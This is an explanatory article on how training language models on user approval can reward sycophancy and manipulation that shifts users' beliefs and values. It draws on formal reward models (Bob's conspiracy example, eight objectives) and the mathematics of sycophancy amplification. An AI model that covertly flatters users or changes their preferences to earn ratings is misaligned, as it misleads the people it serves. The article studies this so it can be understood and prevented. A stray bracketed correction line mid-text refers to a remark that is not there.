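# How training language models for user approval can shift users' values

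## How models are trained on user approval, and what counts as influence

In language model training, user approval is any sign that a user liked a response, such as a thumbs-up, a heart reaction or a return visit the next day. Companies that run chatbots collect these signs and train later versions of their models on some of them. Responses that serve users can win approval, but so can responses that flatter users, mislead them or change what they want. Researchers are trying to work out when training favours this second kind of response and how it affects people.

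A user might ask an assistant whether she should break off contact with her brother after a quarrel over money. She tells only her side of it and already leans towards cutting him off. Many people bring questions like this to chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found about 38,000 requests for personal guidance among some 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, and 12% of those requests concerned relationships.

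### From predicting text to earning ratings

In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, developers adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it assigns high probability to the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. A model at this stage continues the text it is given, whether or not the continuation answers anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a pre-trained Llama model made by Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then produced fragments about a gambling law, plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. Given the woman's question, such a model might write a second forum post about another person's brother.

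Supervised fine-tuning teaches the predictor to answer prompts by training it to reproduce examples of good responses, which developers collect. The classic account of this step and the next two is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used them to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the model on about 13,000 prompts.

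The next step replaces examples with judgments. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, to predict those rankings. The number has a definite meaning. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then its predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

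P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose reply A tells the woman that her brother has treated her badly and she owes him nothing, while reply B asks what he would say about the money and whether she would miss him. The formula predicts that raters will choose each reply half the time if the scores are equal, and A about 73% of the time if A scores one point higher.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model in place of the raters. The language model now serves as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, because a policy that chases the score without restraint finds responses that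 the reward model overrates. Leaving aside an optional term for the original pre-training text, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy under training, π₀ the fine-tuned model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds that the woman gets answer A rather than B by e raised to the power of the score difference divided by β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine-tuned model gives A a probability of 30% and B 70%, that A scores one point higher, and that β is one half. The odds of A then rise by a factor of about 7.4, and its probability goes from 30% to 76%. A moderate preference among raters has made A the model's usual answer, though nobody decided that it should be.

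Developers now combine many reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the company's signals, and adds that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. As Lambert describes, after pre-training, developers run preference training alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. No program can check whether the woman should stop speaking to her brother, so human ratings, or a model's imitation of them, probably matter more for a question like hers.

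### Paid annotators and the people in the conversation

Annotator feedback comes from paid raters, who usually are not the people the responses were written for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had to infer what a stranger wanted from the text of a prompt, and could get it wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) take this as a reason to train on users' feedback directly. They argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while everyday users may care about other things. That is a fair complaint, and user approval carries information that annotators lack, since only the user knows whether an answer addressed what was bothering them.

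User approval is also free to collect, whereas annotators must be paid for each comparison. Users press feedback buttons while using the model, so a company can keep retraining on new reactions for as long as the product runs.

Feedback buttons give developers less information than a ranking does. The developer learns from a thumbs-up that the woman liked the reply she got, but not whether she would have preferred another, because she never saw one. Han and colleagues used an even sparser signal, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot could attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. They built a dataset of a million responses, marked 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that the classifier had enough of them to learn from. They then trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. Under this labelling, a sober reply that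 the woman found useful but never reacted to counts the same as a bad one. The team also noticed that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom send hearts in response to refusals.

A further difference, which matters more for influence, is that user approval comes from the person who took part in the conversation, while the conversations annotators rate usually contain nothing about the annotators themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained on annotator feedback can therefore exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average. Before the woman clicks the thumbs-up, she may have told the assistant that she feels alone, that her friends are tired of the subject and that she wants somebody on her side. An annotator who reads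 the same exchange has no quarrel with the brother and nothing to gain from hearing that he is in the wrong.

Williams and colleagues define feedback gaming as getting good ratings in ways that do not serve the person giving them, and call a user gameable if harmful methods can get positive feedback from that user. Paid raters are gameable too, and when they hold the conversations themselves, much of the contrast between raters and users disappears. The two can still differ in when the feedback arrives. InstructGPT's training scored one response to one prompt, whereas a signal such as a return visit, one of the options Han and colleagues list, arrives after the person has had a day to change.

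### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is a change in a person's beliefs, preferences or values compared with what they would have been without the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally using a person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system influences her if its policy makes any path this state could follow over time more or less likely than it would be under a policy that always does nothing.

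Comparing the woman with herself a month earlier would not isolate the assistant's influence, because people change anyway and she might have cut her brother off without consulting anyone. But "without the system" is also vague, since she could have asked a friend, used a rival chatbot, or lain awake and then phoned him. The assistant's influence depends on which of these alternatives is used for comparison.

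Value shift is narrower than influence and means a lasting change in what a person cares about or judges right. It doesn't include a change in factual belief, such as the woman learning from the assistant that her brother had no legal duty to repay her, or a passing change in mood, such as the conversation leaving her furious until the next morning. Her values have shifted if she comes to believe that nobody owes a relative anything once the relationship stops feeling good, and still believes it a year later. That change will also affect how she treats people other than her brother.

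Influence is not necessarily bad. A tutor who never changed a student's beliefs would be useless, and the woman might ask the assistant to help her see her brother's side. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes persuasion from less respectable forms of influence by whether the person knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it.

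[Correction: the last sentence above, with its stray drafting remark in parentheses, should be struck. The text continues from here.]

Someone who is persuaded is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it. Someone who is coerced is aware of it but does not assent, typically because they are left with only one acceptable option. Someone who is manipulated does not see what is happening. Deception is only one form of manipulation, since true statements can also manipulate. For example, the assistant could recall every unkind thing the woman has reported about her brother and none of the kind ones.

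Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation through four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases its reward in training. If siding with the woman makes her feel vindicated, and people who feel vindicated press thumbs-up, training gives the assistant an incentive to side with her.

In the paper's sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious. The definition distinguishes a reply that happened to inflame the quarrel from a systematic pattern of inflaming quarrels for approval. Several formal tests for intent exist, but they tend to require knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which researchers cannot simply look up in a language model.

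Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change her. The woman can see the thumbs-up button, yet she may have no idea that presses like hers made agreement more likely. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, a status they give to none of the other features. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* goes further:

 the definition in that 2026 paper is covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This suits a chatbot with a secret sales target better than one trained on approval, where no one need have chosen a hidden aim. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same features to legal terms, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation and warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

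Harm is the hardest to define neutrally. One approach is to ask whether the woman would have been better off, on balance, had the assistant acted differently. But if the conversations changed her values, she may now be glad she cut off her brother, even though the idea would have appalled her when she first asked. A definition has to specify which of her judgments counts, and Carroll and colleagues expect any such choice to be contentious in realistic cases.

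### Objective, model and person

The claims that training rewards influence, that the assistant influences its users, and that users have changed are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

The claim that an objective rewards influence is about the training set-up. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define an objective as having an influence incentive when every policy that is best under it changes the person, compared with doing nothing. To show this for the woman's assistant, one would specify how each kind of reply affects her state and how her state affects her ratings, then check that no best policy leaves her as she would have been if the assistant had done nothing. The definition also covers changes that are only by-products of a good answer, so an influence incentive is not necessarily an incentive to manipulate.

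A model may not fully learn to influence users even when its training rewards doing so, which can happen if it has too little data, too little training or limited capacity. It may also influence users without that incentive, by imitating the manipulation common in novels and web pages. Evidence of the tendency comes from the model's responses, ideally from before and after training on approval. Researchers most often measure sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or sound judgment support. It drew wide attention in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall.

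Those percentages describe Claude's replies, not their effect on users. The woman may read that her brother is in the wrong, press thumbs-up, and still ring him that evening. Anthropic says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who used a different assistant or none. To show a shift in values, they would also have to follow people long enough to rule out a passing mood. Even a lasting change would not show that training on approval had produced the replies that caused it.

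A model that has learned to influence people for their approval may carry an internal trace of that tendency in its activations or weights. Researchers could then detect the trace with a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or alter it with a steering vector (a direction added to or removed from activations). Alternatively, the influence may exist only in the training loop's effect on people, with nothing inside the model to distinguish it from ordinary helpfulness.

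## Formal models of users whose preferences the system can change

Standard models of reinforcement learning cannot show whether an objective rewards a system for influencing users' preferences, because they assume a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change and looked for a training objective that would still produce acceptable behavior. They compared eight candidates and found problems with all of them.

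### A reward function that can change

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. At every step the system observes the state, acts and collects a reward. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total over H steps, and H is called the horizon. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds the person:

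M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the rating the person would assign, while in θ, to taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The transition rule becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), so a single action can change both the world and the person. For example, when an assistant tells a woman that her brother has treated her badly, the conversation gets longer, which changes s, and she may become angrier, which changes θ.

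A person in one cognitive state can also rate what happens while she is in another. In the middle of a quarrel the woman may have views about what the assistant should tell her once she has calmed down, and after calming down she will have views about what it told her during the quarrel. Write R(t; θ) for the rating that the person would give to step t if she were in cognitive state θ. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected value of

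R(0; θ) + R(1; θ) + … + R(H−1; θ).

When one policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, it is the natural choice. Otherwise, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous. The person's possible selves disagree about what the system should do, and someone has to decide which selves' ratings count. Formally, this means choosing a utility function U, which scores whole histories of states, cognitive states and actions.

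Folding θ into the ordinary state can turn the problem back into a plain MDP, but only once someone has chosen U, and the choice of U is in dispute. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a given U, an ordinary MDP that stores the full history in its state has exactly the same optimal policies.

The paper writes the do-nothing policy, its baseline for influence, as π_noop, and calls the resulting distribution over paths of cognitive states the person's natural reward evolution. In these symbols, a policy π influences the person if

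P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

An objective U creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under U.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one person, Bob, and a system with two actions. It can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or it can do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. Their ratings are:

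| | Do nothing | Expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

The best policy for natural Bob never exposes him, while the best policy for influenced Bob always does. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose the objective is real-time reward, where Bob rates each action according to his preferences at the time. Natural Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into influenced Bob, who rates every later exposure +100. Over H steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100(H−1) = 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H. Exposure therefore earns more whenever H is at least 3.

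Final reward rates every step by Bob's preferences at the end. If the system has exposed him, he approves of everything in retrospect, including the first exposure. Constant exposure then earns 100H rather than 10H, and a single step is enough to make it worthwhile.

| Horizon H | Do nothing (either objective) | Always expose, real-time reward | Always expose, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
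| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | 400 |

(An appendix table in the paper, for systems that replan at every step, puts Bob's real-time threshold one step earlier. It doesn't do so for a second example with identical numbers, so this is probably a slip.)

Another option is to rate everything the system does by Bob's initial preferences. If Bob did not believe in conspiracies at the start, the best policy under this initial-reward objective is to leave him alone, as one would hope. But if he already believed in them when the developers learned his preferences, the best policy is to keep feeding him conspiracies and to pull him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months may not help, because once locked in, he will ask to stay as he is.

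### Which objective each training method resembles

Developers who train recommender systems with reinforcement learning optimize something close to real-time reward. The reward is typically some form of engagement, such as a click, and reflects the user's cognitive state at that moment. A system that maximizes total clicks has to learn how users respond to it, and it can also exploit patterns in how their tastes shift. Researchers have examined this possibility in simulated recommenders.

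Training a chatbot on user approval can have the same structure. If users rated each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a company trained its model to maximize the total over a conversation, the objective would be similar to real-time reward. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues described this set-up as hypothetical, not as known common practice, but noted that ChatGPT already had the buttons. If each user instead gave a single rating at the end of the conversation, the objective would resemble final reward, under which converting Bob is immediately advantageous.

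On one reading, reward modelling can resemble optimizing for initial reward, meaning the preferences a user has before interacting with the system. Suppose developers learn a personal reward model for a man called Charlie before he starts using a therapy chatbot, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations to maximize that model's score. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot learns to encourage them, including ones he would later have questioned.

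Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the annotator-based method behind InstructGPT, is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as a step. If each fragment of text is a step, the annotator rates the whole response after reading it, which looks like final reward. Flattery and false authority would then both raise the reward, because they influence the annotator before she gives her rating. If each complete reply is a step, training optimizes only the next reply, and the objective is closer to a myopic one.

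These correspondences depend on assumptions that Carroll and colleagues describe in an appendix as idealized. They assume that what the system observes is enough to reveal the rater's cognitive state, that people in the same cognitive state change in the same ways, and that training covers the range of people who will later use the system. The first assumption is fairly plausible when users rate their own conversations, since the conversation and the user's history contain a lot of information about the user. It is much less plausible for paid annotators, who are not part of the conversations they judge. When annotators provide the ratings, the system's direct incentive is to influence them, and Carroll and colleagues leave for future work the question of how far this carries over to users. The final-reward reading also requires each annotator to start every comparison in the same frame of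 mind, which they acknowledge stretches the idea of preference change somewhat.

When the assumptions fail, a reward model averages over many people in many moods, and the result may not match any cognitive state a person could be in. The team thinks such an average is unlikely to balance a person's different selves correctly, and that the correspondences it draws therefore make current practice look better than it is. That seems reasonable, but the team has not proved it. The formalism fits training on user approval better than the annotator-based training that most of the alignment literature discusses.

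### Theorem 1 and the length of the horizon

In Bob's case, the system receives a bad reward for one step and good rewards indefinitely after that. Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this to a class of DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, here called θ_before and θ_after. The person starts in θ_before. All transitions are deterministic, and the person moves to θ_after only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable state. After that, the person never changes back.

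Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the system follows policy π from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state that follows the influence action. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s*, θ_after) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_before) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never influence the person, and ε is a positive number. Then, for a sufficiently large horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive. In words, if the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the unchanged person ever could be, every optimal policy will eventually change her.

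The proof uses a policy that reaches the influence action as fast as it can, takes it, and then copies π. Getting there may lose reward, but it takes a fixed number of steps, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. The advantage over each policy that never influences the user eventually exceeds ε times the number of steps. A finite problem has only finitely many such deterministic policies, so some horizon is long enough for this to hold against all of them.

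Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to Bob, because he reverts when the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and the condition would hold by a wide margin. The theorem also relies on a plain sum in which a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. Developers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ for every step of delay, and then later gains may not make up for an initial loss. With Bob's numbers, exposure increases the total discounted reward over an unlimited horizon only if γ is above 0.55. The condition also compares satisfaction regardless of its source, so a tutor who gives a pupil a lasting love of mathematics could meet it as easily as a system that recruits conspiracy theorists.

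Some researchers have recommended that developers keep horizons short, while others have given examples in which a horizon of one step still produces influence, or in which a longer horizon removes it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten exchanges to change a user's view of her family, a system that never trains on conversations longer than five exchanges can't complete the change during training and be rewarded for it. A longer horizon also allows more time for later rewards to make up for any reward lost while influencing the user. For example, the system can convert Bob in one step, but doing so increases its total reward only once its horizon reaches three steps.

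The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can take into account the later drawbacks of influencing users. In the paper's example, a misleading clickbait headline gets a better immediate response from a trusting user than ordinary news does, but it leaves her disillusioned, and she then gives lower ratings to what comes afterwards. A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait to every trusting user, while one that replans at each step and looks at least two steps ahead sticks to news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons in its recommender.

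Influencing the user can be optimal only over a middle range of horizons. In one constructed example, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step, while leaving the person alone always gives 1. Influence is then optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A recommender may be able to influence users in several ways, each with its own range, so a developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make encouraging addiction optimal.

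Developers may also not know what horizon their system is optimizing over. YouTube's 2016 recommender looked myopic because it chose each video separately, but it chose the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Repeatedly training such a system on what users do and deploying the result amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that is best over the long run. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to get and that real platforms keep changing, so nobody knows how far this happens in practice. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot whose developers score single replies by whether the user returns the next day.

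### Eight objectives, and what goes wrong with each

If no horizon is safe, the problem may be the choice of U. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose ratings they use. In the table below, sums run over the steps from 0 to H−1, EU_θ(π) is the expected total of policy π as rated by θ, and the system maximizes the expected value of each formula unless the entry gives a different rule.

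| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The self who lives through a moment should judge it | Often pays to create a self who is easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_H) | People judge best in retrospect | Ignores every earlier self, so influence is cheaper still |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | The system gains nothing from changing the ratings | Locks in early preferences, and can still change the person |
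| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under π_noop) · R(t; θ) | Follow the person she would have become anyway | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), allowing only policies that leave the path of θ as it would be under π_noop | Forbid influence, then please the person | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ), one step at a time | Hide the future from the system | One-step influence survives, and the system is less capable |
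| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ*) for one chosen θ* | Use the correct self's ratings | Someone has to know which self is correct |
| ParetoUD | EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, and no other such policy is better for one θ and worse for none | Change people only when all their selves gain | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

A system that maximizes initial reward can have an incentive to change the person, even though the developers freeze the ratings. This incentive is probably the easiest to overlook, because frozen ratings seem to remove any reason for influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man also called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but never pursues it if left alone. His assistant could motivate him to do so, but living as a poet would make him miserable and he would come to hate it. Present-day Derek values being a poet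 even if it brings no happiness, so an assistant that maximizes initial reward turns him into a poet and keeps him writing, while the poet himself rates each step at −10.

In this case the system changes Derek's reward function as a side effect of giving him what he asked for. Natural shifts reward fails in the same way, because without the assistant Derek would have stayed ambitious and written nothing, and his ratings would still have favoured poetry. Real-time reward, which did badly in Bob's case, leaves Derek alone. Each objective seems sensible but fails in some example.

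Maximizing real-time reward can also lead a system to influence a user who would prefer inaction both before and after her preferences change. Suppose a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in her first cognitive state, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in her second. Because she rates both options higher in the second state, the system will use influence to move her into it and keep her there until the last step. Over three steps it earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, whereas inaction throughout would earn 15.

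ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the team's own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every reachable self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The other half of the rule, Pareto efficiency, rules out inaction when something better is available. If Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided would be worst, the system may encourage either career. In Bob's and Derek's cases, only inaction qualifies.

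### How much depends on the toy examples

The result in Bob's example depends partly on the numbers chosen. If natural Bob rated exposure at −1,000, exposing him would be worthwhile from a horizon of 13 steps instead of 3, and if influenced Bob gained only 10 from each exposure, it would never be worthwhile. These thresholds apply only to this example. Theorem 1 establishes that, at long horizons, the outcome depends on whether the changed person ends up easier to satisfy. How often that holds for real users is an empirical question. Carroll and colleagues offer the examples as proofs that failures exist and do not estimate how common they are.

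Another objection is that if the ratings are right, the system *should* convert Bob, because he'll be happier. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes one can add ratings across time and compare the ratings of different selves on one scale. They accept the first assumption for the sake of argument, since all eight objectives rely on sums, but take no position on the second. Nor would it help for natural Bob, if he really objects, to report a rating low enough to outweigh all the later pleasure, because influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could continue this way without limit.

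The paper also analyzes a slightly more complex example based on a cooperative cooking game. A human player initially likes only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy whatever job she does. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who enjoys handling onions has three times as many opportunities for reward as one who enjoys handling plates. A robot partner that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until she switches to onions and comes to enjoy handling them. One that maximizes initial reward has an incentive to keep her from ever handling an onion. The example is theoretical and its preference dynamics are assumed, but it shows that a system can influence a user's preferences without persuasion.

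The do-nothing baseline is a more serious weakness. A chatbot that never replies is not a realistic alternative for somebody who has typed a question, and a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait instead, the disillusioned user would have been the natural one and honest news would have counted as influence. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content face the same problem, and have compared recommenders with reverse-chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues think developers have more reason for caution where inaction is hard to define. That is sensible advice, but three of the eight objectives (natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD) still cannot be stated without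 a baseline.

The paper informally defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would infer from her at that moment, so θ includes hunger, mood, bias and false beliefs as well as values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a related problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where a reward function mixes things people want for their own sake with things they want only as means, and so absorbs their beliefs about what leads to what. If the woman stops wanting to phone her brother, she may care less about him, or she may have come to think that phoning would make matters worse, and these two changes can look identical in a DR-MDP built from her ratings.

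Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change of reward function, but they leave it to whoever builds the reward-learning technique to separate the two. The model therefore proves less about value shift than it might appear to, because θ describes how a person rates a system, and her ratings can change without a lasting change in her values. Since a change of belief can also change θ, an objective that forbids all influence on it could forbid an assistant to tell anyone anything useful.

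### Which changes are legitimate

In a parallel example, Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but when energized she does, and thinks she should get it even when she is tired. The ratings and transitions are the same as in Bob's example, with "nudge" in place of "expose". Many people would hesitate to condemn the trainer, even though few would defend the system that converted Bob.

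The two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. This is perhaps the best argument in the paper, because it applies to objectives nobody has thought of yet as well as to the eight in the table. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument, because the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different and a fuller description might distinguish them, though they doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant facts in practice.

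Philosophers have proposed tests that use a person's own judgment. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgment afterwards. The influence on Bob would pass that test, because he approves of it afterwards. Richard Pettigrew pointed out this weakness in 2022 and proposed requiring the person's agreement both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends this condition from single nudges to whole policies. The extended condition rules out influencing Bob, but on the ratings given, it also rules out the trainer pushing Diana. Pettigrew's version is slightly less strict, because it uses the person's overall view, which may give some weight to her other selves, so tired Diana might agree to the push on reflection.

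*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) is a more recent response that adds the missing facts to the model. It argues that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable, so the aim should be to govern it. The model splits the user's cognitive state into beliefs and preferences, and divides preferences into layers that run from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values. It also separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction around them. For example, designers provide the thumbs-up button, while the policy produces the replies that get clicks. The system still tries to improve the user's estimated well-being, but within limits on how it may change the user.

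Kanwal and Tran propose five such limits. The system should not set a person's layers of preference against each other. She should endorse what happened when she looks back at the end. The system should limit how much and how quickly it changes her preferences, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The limit on beliefs distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which the numbers alone could not do. A system that leads Bob to believe false theories violates the limit, but a trainer can get Diana to exercise without violating it. The limit will not distinguish all such cases, because Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements. If an assistant leads the woman to think that nobody owes anything to a relative who makes them unhappy, it has not violated the limit, because she has made no factual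 mistake.

Looking back from the end has the weakness of final reward, because a convert endorses his conversion. That leaves much of the work to the limit on the amount of change. For a baseline policy π_base and some measure of distance d, the influence at step t is

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π_base] ).

No Δ(t) may exceed a cap, and the sum of the Δ(t) values must stay within a budget. The formula compares average preference states, so it can miss changes that cancel out. For example, a system might be equally likely to turn an undecided person into a fervent believer or a fervent sceptic. If the baseline leaves her undecided, the average may be the same under both policies, which would make the measured influence zero. The definition by Carroll and colleagues compares whole distributions, so it would capture the change.

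Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor, and they accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Their criticism that ParetoUD collapses into inaction is slightly overstated, because its efficiency condition rules out inaction whenever all of a person's selves would prefer something else, as in Taylor's case. But the practical worry is fair, and Carroll and colleagues share it. Kanwal and Tran's newer framework leaves a lot open, including the distance measure, the budget, the cap and the choice of baseline. They present it as a sketch and did not test it on any data.

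Carroll and colleagues are less pessimistic than their table of failures might imply. They say their analysis, together with earlier philosophy, suggests there may be no definitive objective, but they don't claim to have proved that a good one is impossible. People help friends, pupils and patients through large changes without any theory of whose preferences count, mostly in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable. Perhaps AI systems could learn to do the same. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a friend who talks the woman through her quarrel usually knows the brother too, and will have to live with her opinion of the advice for years. And no one has adjusted the friend's way of giving advice, over millions of conversations, towards whatever made people click a button.

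## Why optimizing for approval increases agreement, and how agreement moves a user

A language model can become more agreeable even when it would gain nothing from changing its users. In the DR-MDPs of Carroll and colleagues, influencing a user usually increases reward because the changed user gives higher ratings later. But agreement can also increase when training scores one reply at a time and users' preferences stay fixed, as long as agreeable replies score a little higher than corrections. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens and how large the effect is.

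### How training reweights a model's replies

They start from the same penalized reward that InstructGPT's training maximized. For a prompt x, the policy that maximizes it is

π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is again the starting model, or base model, and Z(x) is the average of e^(β·r) over its replies to x. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This β is the inverse of InstructGPT's penalty strength, so a larger β now means stronger optimization. Training only moves probability among replies the base model already gives.

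Let g(x, y) equal 1 when reply y endorses a false belief that the user expresses in x, and 0 when it corrects her. The average of g is then the rate of sycophantic replies. Theorem 1 gives the exact change in that rate:

average of g under π_β − average of g under π₀ = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z(x).

The covariance is over the base model's replies. It is positive, and sycophancy rises, exactly when sycophantic replies have larger weights e^(β·r) on average than corrections. The right-hand side depends only on the base model and the reward, so a developer could in principle estimate the change before training.

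Because g is either 0 or 1, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two groups. Write p₁ for the probability that the base model agrees and p₀ for the probability that it corrects the user, and write m₁ and m₀ for the average of e^(β·r) within each group. The change is

p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x).

In one of the prompts Shapira and colleagues used, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think the answer is yes. The correct answer is no. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model agrees 30% of the time, and that agreement gets a reward of 1 and correction gets 0. At β = 1, m₁ is about 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 1.52, so agreement increases by 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. At β = 2, which corresponds to the penalty strength of one half in the earlier example of the woman's two replies, it again rises to about 76%.

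Because of the factor p₁ · p₀, agreement changes little when the base model already gives the same answer nearly every time. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap at β = 1 would raise agreement to just under 3%.

When β is small, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change is approximately β · Cov(g, r). Its direction then depends only on which group has the higher average reward. By Theorem 2, sycophancy rises for every β up to some positive limit if the covariance between g and the reward is positive on average over prompts. In the muscle example, the approximation predicts 51% at β = 1, while the exact value is 54%.

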